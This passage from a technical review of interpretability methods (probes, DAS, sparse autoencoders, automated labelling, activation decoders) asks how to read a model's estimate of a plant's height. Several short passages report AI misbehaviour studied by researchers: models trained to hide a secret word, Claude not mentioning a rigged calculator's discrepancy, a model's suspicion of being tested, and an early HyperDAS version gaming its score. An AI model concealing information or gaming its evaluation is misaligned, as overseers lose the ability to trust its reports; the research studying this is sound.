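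The elevation direction may simply represent "a larger number". Pushing activations along it would then raise any elevation the model outputs, even if those activations contained little about the particular town's altitude. The large side effects support this explanation. The model may also compute elevation somewhere other than where Heinzerling and Inui made their edits, since they chose that location by testing a single property. Or the model's outputs may be guesses, which would vary too erratically for any probe to predict well. The two scores also measure different things, because $R^2$ depends on how large the errors are and the rank correlation depends only on order.

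If height behaved like elevation, a researcher whose edit changed the model's answer from "bush" to "tree" wouldn't know what height the model had started from, or whether the edit concerned height at all. To check whether it did, the researcher could make the same edit and ask how many fence posts are in the photograph. If the count also went up, the direction would probably be a general scale of size or number.

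### When a swap works for the wrong reason

A swap can also produce exactly the right output through a part of the network that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it if it were not always 0.

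Suppose $x$ is a plant's height. In the run for a 1 m plant, we replace the component along the direction that weights the first two units equally with the component from a 5 m plant's run. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for a 5 m plant. But the third unit, the only one that normally carries the height to the output, still holds 1. The swap works because the first unit differs between the plants and the second can affect the output, although neither does both.

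Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In their test, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of some milk, and the model correctly fills in "Mary" as the person who gets it. They used DAS to search the hidden units of one layer for a direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second. Earlier work had found no significant contribution to this task from that layer, but swaps along the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 47%. The drop was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. Swapping all the hidden units together slightly increased that preference. They also found effective directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such a direction reveals little about what the layer does.

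They had much better results in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Swaps there flipped 75% of answers, and still flipped 63% after they removed the part that the relevant later components ignore. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and checking them by more than their effect on the output. (Their analysis may also explain Hase's finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.)

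In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented DAS, object to calling such results illusions. They point out that the direction in the hidden units flipped only 4% of answers, which they would count as finding nothing. Their own searches gave the same 4% in the hidden units and about 70% in the residual stream, so the two groups largely agree about where the method works.

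Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is an unfair test. When they apply it to the third unit of the small network, which everyone accepts as the right one, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the output falls only because the remaining part has a length below one. Rescaling it to length one, as a swap along a line requires, brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the misleading direction, so we can't tell from the small network whether the test is fair.

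Emneby and colleagues say they limit the risk of misleading swaps by copying only values that the source really has. The three-unit example does this too, but the combination of values after the swap never occurs naturally. Their choice of the residual stream is probably the better safeguard.

Wu and colleagues' most useful objection for studying height is that a direction trained on a single pair of facts may simply make the model return the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues had also trained directions this way, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues say that DAS needs many training examples and a test on new ones. Training DAS to turn "bush" into "tree" would have the same weakness, because it could find a direction for the answer rather than for height. It would be safer to train on the question "how tall is this plant?" across many species,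 and then test the direction on whether a plant is a bush or a tree, a question the training never included.

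## Can the search for the right place in the network be automated?

To find a model's estimate of height by the methods described so far, a researcher would have to decide that height matters, collect examples of known height, choose a layer and a token, fit a probe or train a direction, check it by intervention, and recognise when she had found nothing. McCluskey's proposal depends on a machine doing all of this for whatever feature a question involves.

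| Job | How far software does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the features | A language model can suggest them, as GPT-4 did for the oak, but the model under study may not use them |
| Producing labelled examples | Language models can write yes-or-no examples in text, but somebody still has to measure the plants in photographs |
| Choosing the layer and token | A program can try every combination, and one trained network chooses the token itself |
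| Fitting | Fully automatic |
| Checking by intervention | A program can make the change and a language model can grade the result, but a person decides what result to expect |
| Reporting that nothing is there | Hardly at all |

### Having a language model write the examples

The most direct approach is to keep the ordinary probe and generate its training data automatically. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for hundreds of concepts, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models from Google. For a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 replies to assorted instructions and worked the bridge into each one. The Gemma model's usual replies to other instructions supplied 72 examples without the bridge. The examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent for the whole set. For the test, GPT-4o-mini wrote misleading passages that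 used a related word in another sense. For height, that might be a passage about high prices.

The simplest method they tried, difference in means, needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it,

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}},$$

and scores new text by how far its activations lie along $w$. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference in means averaged 0.942 and an ordinary linear probe 0.940. These numbers look excellent, but a predictor that only counted the words in each passage got 0.914. Passages about the bridge presumably tend to contain "bridge", and a probe trained on them may have learned little more than that.

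AxBench used only yes-or-no labels, so it didn't test whether a method can read a height, but difference in means would be easy to adapt. Suppose the short plants average 2 m and the tall ones 6 m. Then $w$ corresponds to a 4 m difference in height, and adding half of it should raise the model's estimate by 2 m, provided the model represents heights along a straight line. If the tall plants are redwoods and the short ones leather oaks, $w$ will also contain whatever separates the species. In text, a program could avoid this by generating thousands of sentences like the ones about the 4 m fence, with almost no effort. For pictures, it could draw artificial plants of chosen heights.

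Wu and colleagues chose the layers themselves. A program could instead try every layer and token, which for a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens means 640 places. With so many to choose from, a separate test set becomes essential. If none of the 640 probes had learned anything, the luckiest would typically have a correlation of about 0.47 with the true heights of 40 test plants, and about 0.15 with those of 400. (This treats the places as independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.)

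### Training and labelling a dictionary

With a sparse autoencoder, the order is reversed. Training finds the directions first, and somebody works out afterwards what they mean. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe one as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows. For activations $x$, it computes a value for each latent and then a reconstruction,

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

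where $\sigma$ sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. Activating one more latent is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. No labels enter into this, so one run of training covers every concept at once.

Each latent $f$ has its own direction $d_f$, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. To intervene, researchers set the latent to a chosen value $\alpha$, compute the new reconstruction, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The other terms cancel, which leaves

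$$x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f.$$

This is the familiar step along a direction, so everything said about side effects and oversized steps applies here too.

Searching a dictionary for "height" requires labels for its latents. EleutherAI, a research group, published a procedure for writing them in July 2024. A program collects passages in which a latent is active and highlights the words where it is most active. A language model uses these passages to write a short description of the latent. A language model then tests the description by using it to pick out, from five new passages at a time, those in which the latent should be active.

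EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At those rates, labelling all 131,072 latents in the Llama dictionary that has a "height" latent would cost between $100 and $750, so cost is no longer a serious obstacle.

The quality of the labels is a bigger problem, especially for quantities. If a latent rose steadily with height, its strongest examples would all be redwoods and skyscrapers, and a model given only those would write "very tall things". EleutherAI found that descriptions based on the strongest examples were generally too narrow, and that drawing examples from the whole range helped. But the descriptions are still tested only on whether a latent is active, not how strongly. In an older test, a language model predicts the strength at every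 word. With GPT-4o mini, that test cost $4,700 per million latents, compared with $125 for the yes-or-no test. It would still cost only about $600 for the Llama dictionary, which seems worth paying for a feature like height.

Pictures add another difficulty. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studies models that accept pictures, and its labelling procedure uses at most the five strongest examples. Adding heatmaps of where the model was attending typically raised the labels' F1 score by about 0.2. (F1 combines the share of true cases a label covers with the share of its matches that are correct.) *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead gives the labelling model a written caption for each patch of an image, with the latent's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale suits a graded feature, but the captions may lack the measurements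 needed to identify one. For example, one caption describes a lush field with long and short blades of grass but doesn't give their lengths. A labelling model that sees only such captions would struggle to discover that a latent tracks metres.

### Labels that miss what a latent does

A label written from the passages that activate a latent also doesn't describe how the latent affects the model's answers. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that is active on phrases about bidding and competition but raises the scores of words for war.

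The researchers tested each label by amplifying its latent while the model wrote, then doing the same for two random latents. They asked another language model which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, the usual labels picked out the right text 49% of the time for latents in the residual stream and 35% of the time for those in the MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately). Combining the usual evidence with lists of the words each latent promoted raised these scores to between 65% and 67% in the residual stream and about 50% in the MLP layers. The new labels were usually also better at predicting what activates a latent.

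The problem was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the usual labels for the residual stream already scored 72% and the best combination scored 75%. How much the labels miss therefore varies a good deal between dictionaries. Amplifying a latent labelled "plant height" might only make the model write "feet" more often. To find out, one would have to amplify it and ask the model whether the plant is a tree.

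### Dictionaries against simple probes

AxBench compared dictionaries with simpler methods on detecting a concept and on steering, which means making the model include the concept in its replies. A language model gave each steered reply three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades.

| Method | Detecting (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
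|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The researchers took the concepts from latents' labels on Neuronpedia, so the last row measures how well each latent detects the concept in its own label. The latents did not do this very well. When the researchers ignored the labels and picked whichever latent best separated the training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This suggests that the dictionaries contained useful latents but the labels often pointed to the wrong ones. Someone looking for height would do better to check which latents rise and fall with measured heights than to search the labels for "height". But that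 check requires the same data as training a probe, and probes did slightly better than latents chosen this way.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but the second worst of the twelve for steering, as one would expect from Emneby and colleagues' analysis. The success of ReFT-r1 suggests that an automated pipeline should train its direction on reading and intervention together.

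Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which dictionaries would have an advantage. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained five ordinary kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes on the 16 or 128 dictionary latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on new data. With plenty of training data, they picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including dictionary probes among the options slightly lowered the average score. Including them also didn't help when examples were few, classes were lopsided or some labels were wrong. The researchers left out numerical targets because people mostly think of latents as on or off, so this study also lacks the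 comparison that matters most for height.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that the dictionaries are somewhat more useful than they had seemed. They matched latents to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, such as "baseball". They counted a latent as detecting a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site and ran the steering test from AxBench. On several sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model, but worse than a prompt.

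They were also surprised to find that choosing latents purely by what activated them worked almost as well as also checking their effect on the output. This is encouraging, but because the result concerns only the best matches, it shows that some latents do what a good label describes, not that every concept has such a latent. Someone who wants the model's estimate of height needs a latent for height, and there may not be one.

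### One latent for height, eight, or none

A dictionary might represent height with a single latent whose activation increases with the plant's height, with many latents that each cover a range of heights, or not at all. The result depends on the shape in which the model stores heights and on the penalty $\lambda$.

Suppose first that the model stores height along a straight line, so that a plant of $h$ metres contributes $h$ times a direction of length one. A single latent with the value $h$ can then represent every height, but the penalty for activating it can make the autoencoder miss short plants. Leaving the latent off adds $h^2$ in squared error, and activating it adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so an autoencoder that minimised the total would leave it off whenever $h$ was below $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, every plant under 1 m would read as zero, whereas an ordinary probe has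 no such threshold.

Now suppose that the model places heights from 0 to 8 m evenly around half a circle of radius $R$. The autoencoder could reconstruct every point exactly with two active latents, at a cost of $2\lambda$. Or it could use eight latents, each pointing to the middle of a 1 m range, and activate one at a time. The average squared error is then about $0.013R^2$, so the total cost is

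$$\lambda + 0.013R^2,$$

which is cheaper whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $0.013R^2$. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows the same thing on a full circle, where dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents divide the circle into arcs. It also warns that covering one common feature with many latents may use up those that rarer features need. If a model rarely has to think about how tall plants are, their heights might get no latent at all.

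Dividing height into ranges makes it harder to read. The latent for 2 to 3 m has exactly the same value for a plant of 2.1 m as for one of 2.9 m, and its value changes by less than 2% across the whole range. A researcher would learn which one-metre range the estimate falls in, but very little about where in that range it falls.

It also makes height harder to change. Raising the estimate from 2.5 m to 4.5 m requires turning off the latent for 2 to 3 m and turning on the one for 4 to 5 m. Leaving the first on as well would combine the two directions into one for 3.5 m, at 1.85 times the usual distance from the centre. The model would never produce such activations in ordinary use, so its answer might be meaningless.

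Real dictionaries seem to mix the two solutions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that some latents cover a narrow range, others cover a wide one, and several duplicate one another. In an artificial test with known curves, a small group of latents represented each whole curve best when about four latents were active at a time. The paper proposes looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, because a single latent from such a group may look meaningless or be mislabeled.

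Once a researcher has the right group of latents, she can recover the height by fitting a weighted sum of them to the measured heights of plants. This is a regression probe that uses latents instead of raw activations. It is an open question whether it would recover heights better than a probe on the activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that it would.

### HyperDAS and the choice of token

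*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the search than the other methods. It trains a second network to choose both the token and the directions from a written description, whereas with distributed alignment search (DAS) a person still has to choose the token.

In their main example, the description is "the country of a city" and the two inputs are "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". The second network reads the description together with the activations of Llama 3 8B on both inputs. It scores every pair of tokens, one from each input, and picks "nna" (the end of "Vienna") and "Paris". Then it picks the directions. It starts from a fixed set $R'$ of directions at right angles to each other, computes a vector $v$ from the description and the activations, and reflects the whole set as if in a mirror at right angles to $v$:

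$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right).$$

A reflection keeps the directions at right angles to each other, so the network can adapt them to each concept by producing one vector. The experiments used 128 directions out of 4,096. Finally, a swap copies the values along these directions from "Paris" to "nna", after which the model should complete "Vienna is in" with "France".

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a set of prompts about cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. The score averages how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves another attribute unchanged. HyperDAS averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that always used the last token of the name. For physical objects, it changed the intended attribute 92.7% of the time and left others unchanged 97.2% of the time. These two figures combine results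 for colour, category, texture and size, so they don't show how well HyperDAS did on size alone, the attribute closest to height. HyperDAS has also not been tested by setting a height in metres.

Typing "the height of the plant" into HyperDAS would not be enough to get the answer. Sun and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of swaps for physical objects alone, each with a known correct output. They tested it on new prompts about the same attributes, so they did not show that it works for attributes it wasn't trained on. HyperDAS also doesn't choose the layer, so they ran it at several and kept the best. Training took about 2.4 times as much computation as the older method. To get a height in metres, someone would still have to fit a probe to the values along the 128 directions it finds.

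The network chose very similar directions for latitude and longitude, which suggests that it might also fail to separate height from trunk diameter. For Nobel laureates, where two of the five attributes were quantities (both years), it changed the intended attribute slightly less often than the older method did (55.4% against 56.0%).

A network this flexible may also score well without finding anything in the model. An early version learned to do nothing whenever the question was about a different attribute from the one in the description, which earned it a perfect score for leaving other attributes alone. Sun and colleagues stopped this by withholding the question. The final version usually copies from the last token of a city's name and writes to the second-last. If the model kept a belief in one place, one would expect to read and change it there. When the researchers forced HyperDAS to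 treat both inputs alike, the average fell to 76.9%, barely better than the older method. So part of its advantage may come from finding places convenient for changing answers.

### Agents that run the experiments

A language model could also form a guess, run an experiment and revise the guess, as a researcher does. The best-known system of this kind is MAIA (multimodal automated interpretability agent), which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. It writes and runs code to experiment on parts of image networks and describes what those parts respond to.

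*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that running MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 neurons (single activations) cost about $65 for one image network and $116 for another. That is at least 100 times as much per item as EleutherAI's estimate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though EleutherAI's figure is for text rather than images. At these rates, examining all 131,072 latents of a dictionary would cost $85,000 or more. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested the sensible compromise of labelling everything cheaply and using agents only for the doubtful cases.

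The open models that the researchers tried in place of GPT-4o failed to write working code or lost track of the images. Those models are now old, and in 2025 other researchers presented OpenMAIA, a version built on open models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) moves from single neurons to circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together, and examines whether agents can explain them.

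Finding where a network represents height reverses MAIA's task, which is to work out what a given neuron means. An agent could do this, since it could write code for every step in the table of jobs: generating the fence sentences, sweeping the layers, fitting a ridge probe, running the swaps, and asking the model about fence posts to check for side effects. But describing 100 neurons is not evidence that an agent can do this search reliably, and the re-run of MAIA did not attempt it.

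### When there is nothing to find

If a model has no estimate of height when it answers "bush", an automated search should report that it found nothing, but none of these methods is built to do so. A sweep returns the best of its 640 probes, a dictionary search returns the closest latent, and HyperDAS returns 128 directions whatever the description. Somebody has to decide how bad a score counts as a failure. In the re-run of MAIA, about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in the other got no description the first time, so the researchers ran those again until each had one. That is reasonable for comparing descriptions, but it would be a mistake in a search where "nothing" may be the right answer.

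A failed search is also hard to interpret. The model may represent height even if a dictionary has no latent for it, because dictionaries are incomplete. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents. A sweep of straight-line probes can miss a value that lies on a curve, and HyperDAS has the same limitation.

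A researcher could test how far to trust such a search by running it on networks where the answer is known. She could train one small network to classify plants by height and another to classify the same plants by leaf shape, using plants whose height and leaf shape vary independently. She could then count how often the search correctly finds that height affects the first network's answers, and how often it wrongly finds that height affects the second's.

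## Can another model be trained to say what the activations mean?

An activation decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words or answer questions about them. In principle, it is the most general way to automate the search. A researcher could give the decoder the activations from the point where a model called the oak a bush and ask, "How tall does the model take this plant to be?" She could then ask about the trunk without measuring any plants or fitting another probe. This only works if the decoder gets the number right, and so far researchers have mostly tested whether decoders get the right word or topic.

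### LatentQA and activation oracles

Training a decoder requires activations whose meaning is already known. In LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, a commercial language model wrote a prompt meant to put some attribute into the activations, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, along with a question about the attribute and the answer. The researchers ran the prompt through the target model (the one under study) and recorded its activations. They then fed the activations and the question to a copy of the model and trained the copy to give the answer.

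According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one weakness is that what the copy learns may not generalise. The training data may also have been at fault. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that many of the questions concern details that are hard to recover from the activations, which may teach a decoder to guess. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained decoder.

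Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of tasks. Their prompt to the decoder contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the decoder's second layer, they add one of the target's activation vectors, $v$, to the decoder's own activations $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The decoder trained on LatentQA's questions, on yes-or-no questions about texts ("Is this sentiment positive?"), and on predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after those whose activations were recorded. The last task can use any text because it needs no labels. Together these made about a million examples, and training a decoder for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU).

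The formula keeps the direction of $v$ but discards its length, which could remove information about quantities such as height. In the toy network from the start, where the height is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, (1.2, 1.6) means 2 m and (2.4, 3.2) means 4 m. These vectors point the same way, so the decoder would receive the same input for both. Real activations have thousands of entries, most of which have little to do with height, so a change in a plant's height would also change the vector's direction slightly, and the decoder should still receive some information about height.

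Karvonen and colleagues tested their decoders on models that withhold information. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their system, built at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector $h$ and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to produce the original vector. If its attempt is $\hat{h}$, training rewards the verbalizer with

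$$-\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2,$$

so it learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor. The overall score is the fraction of variance explained, which is $R^2$ for whole vectors, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This reward doesn't require readable English. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation. A penalty for drifting from that style kept later descriptions readable.

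The verbalizer doesn't answer questions. Someone who wants to know what the model believes about the oak's height would have to hope that the description mentions it, or train the verbalizer further to answer questions, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried. The method also takes a lot of compute. Most of the training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs (576 GPU-hours), and each description is about 500 tokens long.

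### Models trained to explain themselves

A decoder can also learn from experiments on the target model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three kinds of experiment and trained models to predict the results in words. They tested whether a model explains itself better than another model explains it.

In one task, an explainer model described what kind of text activates a given direction. A separate model used each description to predict how strongly the direction would be active at each word, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the actual values. For directions taken from whole activation vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.50 when the explainer was a trained copy of the same model and 0.21 when it was Qwen3-8B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.34 at best.

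In another task, the explainer had to predict the result of an intervention. The researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and, if so, to what. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer got both parts right.

| Model to be explained | Itself, trained | Itself, trained without seeing the inserted activations | The other model, trained | Itself, untrained |
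|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 3.2 |

A trained copy of each model explained that model best. This advantage probably comes largely from sharing a format rather than from self-knowledge. When Belinda Li and colleagues first trained an input layer to line up the small model's activations with those of the 70B model, the larger model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.34. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found a bigger gap with LatentQA's method. A Llama decoder reading Llama's activations got 41 to 84% of simple facts right, depending on the kind of fact, while a Ministral decoder reading the same activations got 0 to 20%. A decoder for reading an oak's height from a model's activations should therefore be built from a copy of that model.

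The intervention task is close to what a feature-based explanation needs. Researchers would first need a reliable way to set a model's believed height for a plant. They could then record the height at which the model switches from "bush" to "tree" for thousands of plants, and train a copy to predict the switch for new ones. But the copy might learn to do this without relying much on the activations. In the third column of the table, the trained models lost only 3 or 4 points when they could see the sentence and the location of the change but not the inserted activations.

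### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders are often false in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims were at least related to the text. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and not relying on single claims.

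That advice is sensible for somebody looking for hidden motives, but it rules out most of what we want to know about the oak. We need details such as "2 m", not just a theme such as "the model is judging the size of a shrub". A description with the right theme but the wrong number would be no more informative than a latent labelled "height".

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support ranged from 76% for Gemma 3 27B to 93% for Qwen2.5 7B. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the sentence was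 about his real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

Those percentages overstate how much is false, because a correct statement about what the model expects to come next would count as unsupported, as would a correct height that the model had worked out for itself. The descriptions also carried enough information that another language model, shown only the description, could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 97% of the time.

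Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders on three models and found that invented content increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly constant. Lek and colleagues proposed a different reward, which favours descriptions that make the whole range of compatible activations more predictable. This reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims to between 61% and 73%, which is still far too high for a reliable measurement.

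### Why the reward barely touches a number

The reward gives the verbalizer little reason to get a height right, because a height probably accounts for very little of the variance in the activations. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment on birth years, the variance was 3.8 along the ridge probe's direction and 25,570 along the direction that varied most. A description that conveyed the position along the probe's direction perfectly, and was otherwise unchanged, would raise the fraction of variance explained by at most

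$$\frac{3.8}{25{,}570} \approx 0.00015.$$

The autoencoder first rescales all activations to the same length, which would change this figure, perhaps by a lot. But an autoencoder that scores 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the information about a feature like height could easily be in that 30%.

The reward also doesn't discourage false precision. Suppose the verbalizer's estimates of a plant's height are accurate only to within half a metre, but it always writes something like "2.13 m". The reconstructor learns from many examples how far off such numbers tend to be, and treats "2.13 m" as "about 2 m". Writing "2.13 m" then gets as much reward as writing "about 2 m". A reader who hasn't seen those examples would assume the estimate is accurate to the centimetre.

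Decoders do sometimes report exact numbers correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on it. The researchers confirmed this with a separate method, which found internal features for numbers ending in 91. This is encouraging, but it is a single case that the researchers chose to present. A whole number that the model is about to write is also easier to put into words than an estimate it never states.

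Apparently nobody has published a test of how far off a decoder's answers are when it is asked for a size, a date or a measurement. Such a test would not be hard to run. A program could generate sentences like those about the 4 m fence and plot the decoder's answers against the heights those sentences imply.

Such a test should probably include yes-or-no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that decoders based on Qwen tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On one task, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated true cases from false ones with an AUROC of 0.83. For height, one could compare these scores across a series of thresholds (over 1 m, over 2 m and so on). This might reveal both the estimate and its uncertainty, but one would first have to check how the size of the gap corresponds to confidence.

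### Reading the height or guessing it

A decoder is itself a language model and has learned facts about plants. If it can identify from the activations that the text is about a leather oak, it can answer "about 2 m" from its own training, whatever the target model believes. The answer would look plausible and often be close to the true height.

Millicent Li and colleagues showed that earlier tests could not rule this out. The test questions were about facts such as the currency of a country that the target was reading about. LatentQA's method answered 64% of the questions correctly with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also scored 64% when it received the original text instead of the activations. The researchers also trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations, and answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well on most tasks.

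Their stricter test gave the target model knowledge that the decoder lacked. They trained the target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, then had the decoder read its activations on prompts about those people. The decoder got none of the attributes right. In a milder version, they used real foods, countries and sports, but shuffled them so that a person's name gave no clue to the attributes. The decoder was right at most 8% of the time, and it more often gave the attributes that would have suited the name than the ones the target had learned.

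They also ran the test in reverse by training the decoder on facts about invented people whom the target had never encountered. If the decoder's answers had come only from what the target had learned, it should have scored 0, but it scored between 12% and 45%. For the leather oak, this decoder would be giving us its own belief about the height instead of the target's.

Later decoders do only a little better. On their own version of the shuffled test, Karvonen and colleagues got about 14% with open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied Anthropic's released autoencoders to models that had learned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the hidden word at 14 to 27% of positions, even though nobody had trained the autoencoders on the altered models. So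 these decoders sometimes extract information that the text doesn't state.

The same test would work for height. A researcher could train a model on documents that describe leather oaks as 40 m tall, and then read its activations with a decoder made from an unaltered copy. An answer of "2 m" would show that the decoder was drawing on what the unaltered copy had learned about leather oaks instead of reading the activations.

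Repeating the question helps with random mistakes but not with this one. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. But a decoder that has learned to answer "about 2 m" for every leather oak would give that answer all ten times and pass the check.

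### Setting the value first

A more direct check is to move the activations along a height direction from 1 m to 8 m, keeping the plant the same, and see whether the decoder's answer follows. A decoder that reads the height should output each new value, while one that infers it from the species would give the same answer throughout.

The nearest published experiment concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed its activations towards or away from that suspicion on six sets of test questions. On all six, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often after a push towards suspicion and less often after a push away. They caution that the measure is only relative, so signs of suspicion in 20% of transcripts don't mean that Claude is 20% confident. Estimating a height in metres would require calibrated descriptions, which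 this experiment doesn't provide.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looks would have responded to the same pushes in the same way. Similarly, if a "height" direction actually made everything about the plant bigger, a decoder might report a greater height without showing that the direction had changed height specifically.

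### Rebuilding the activations from the text

Researchers can use the reconstructor to check a description without outside measurements. If the description includes "2 m", they can change it to "4 m", rebuild the activations from both versions, and see which result is closer to the original activations.

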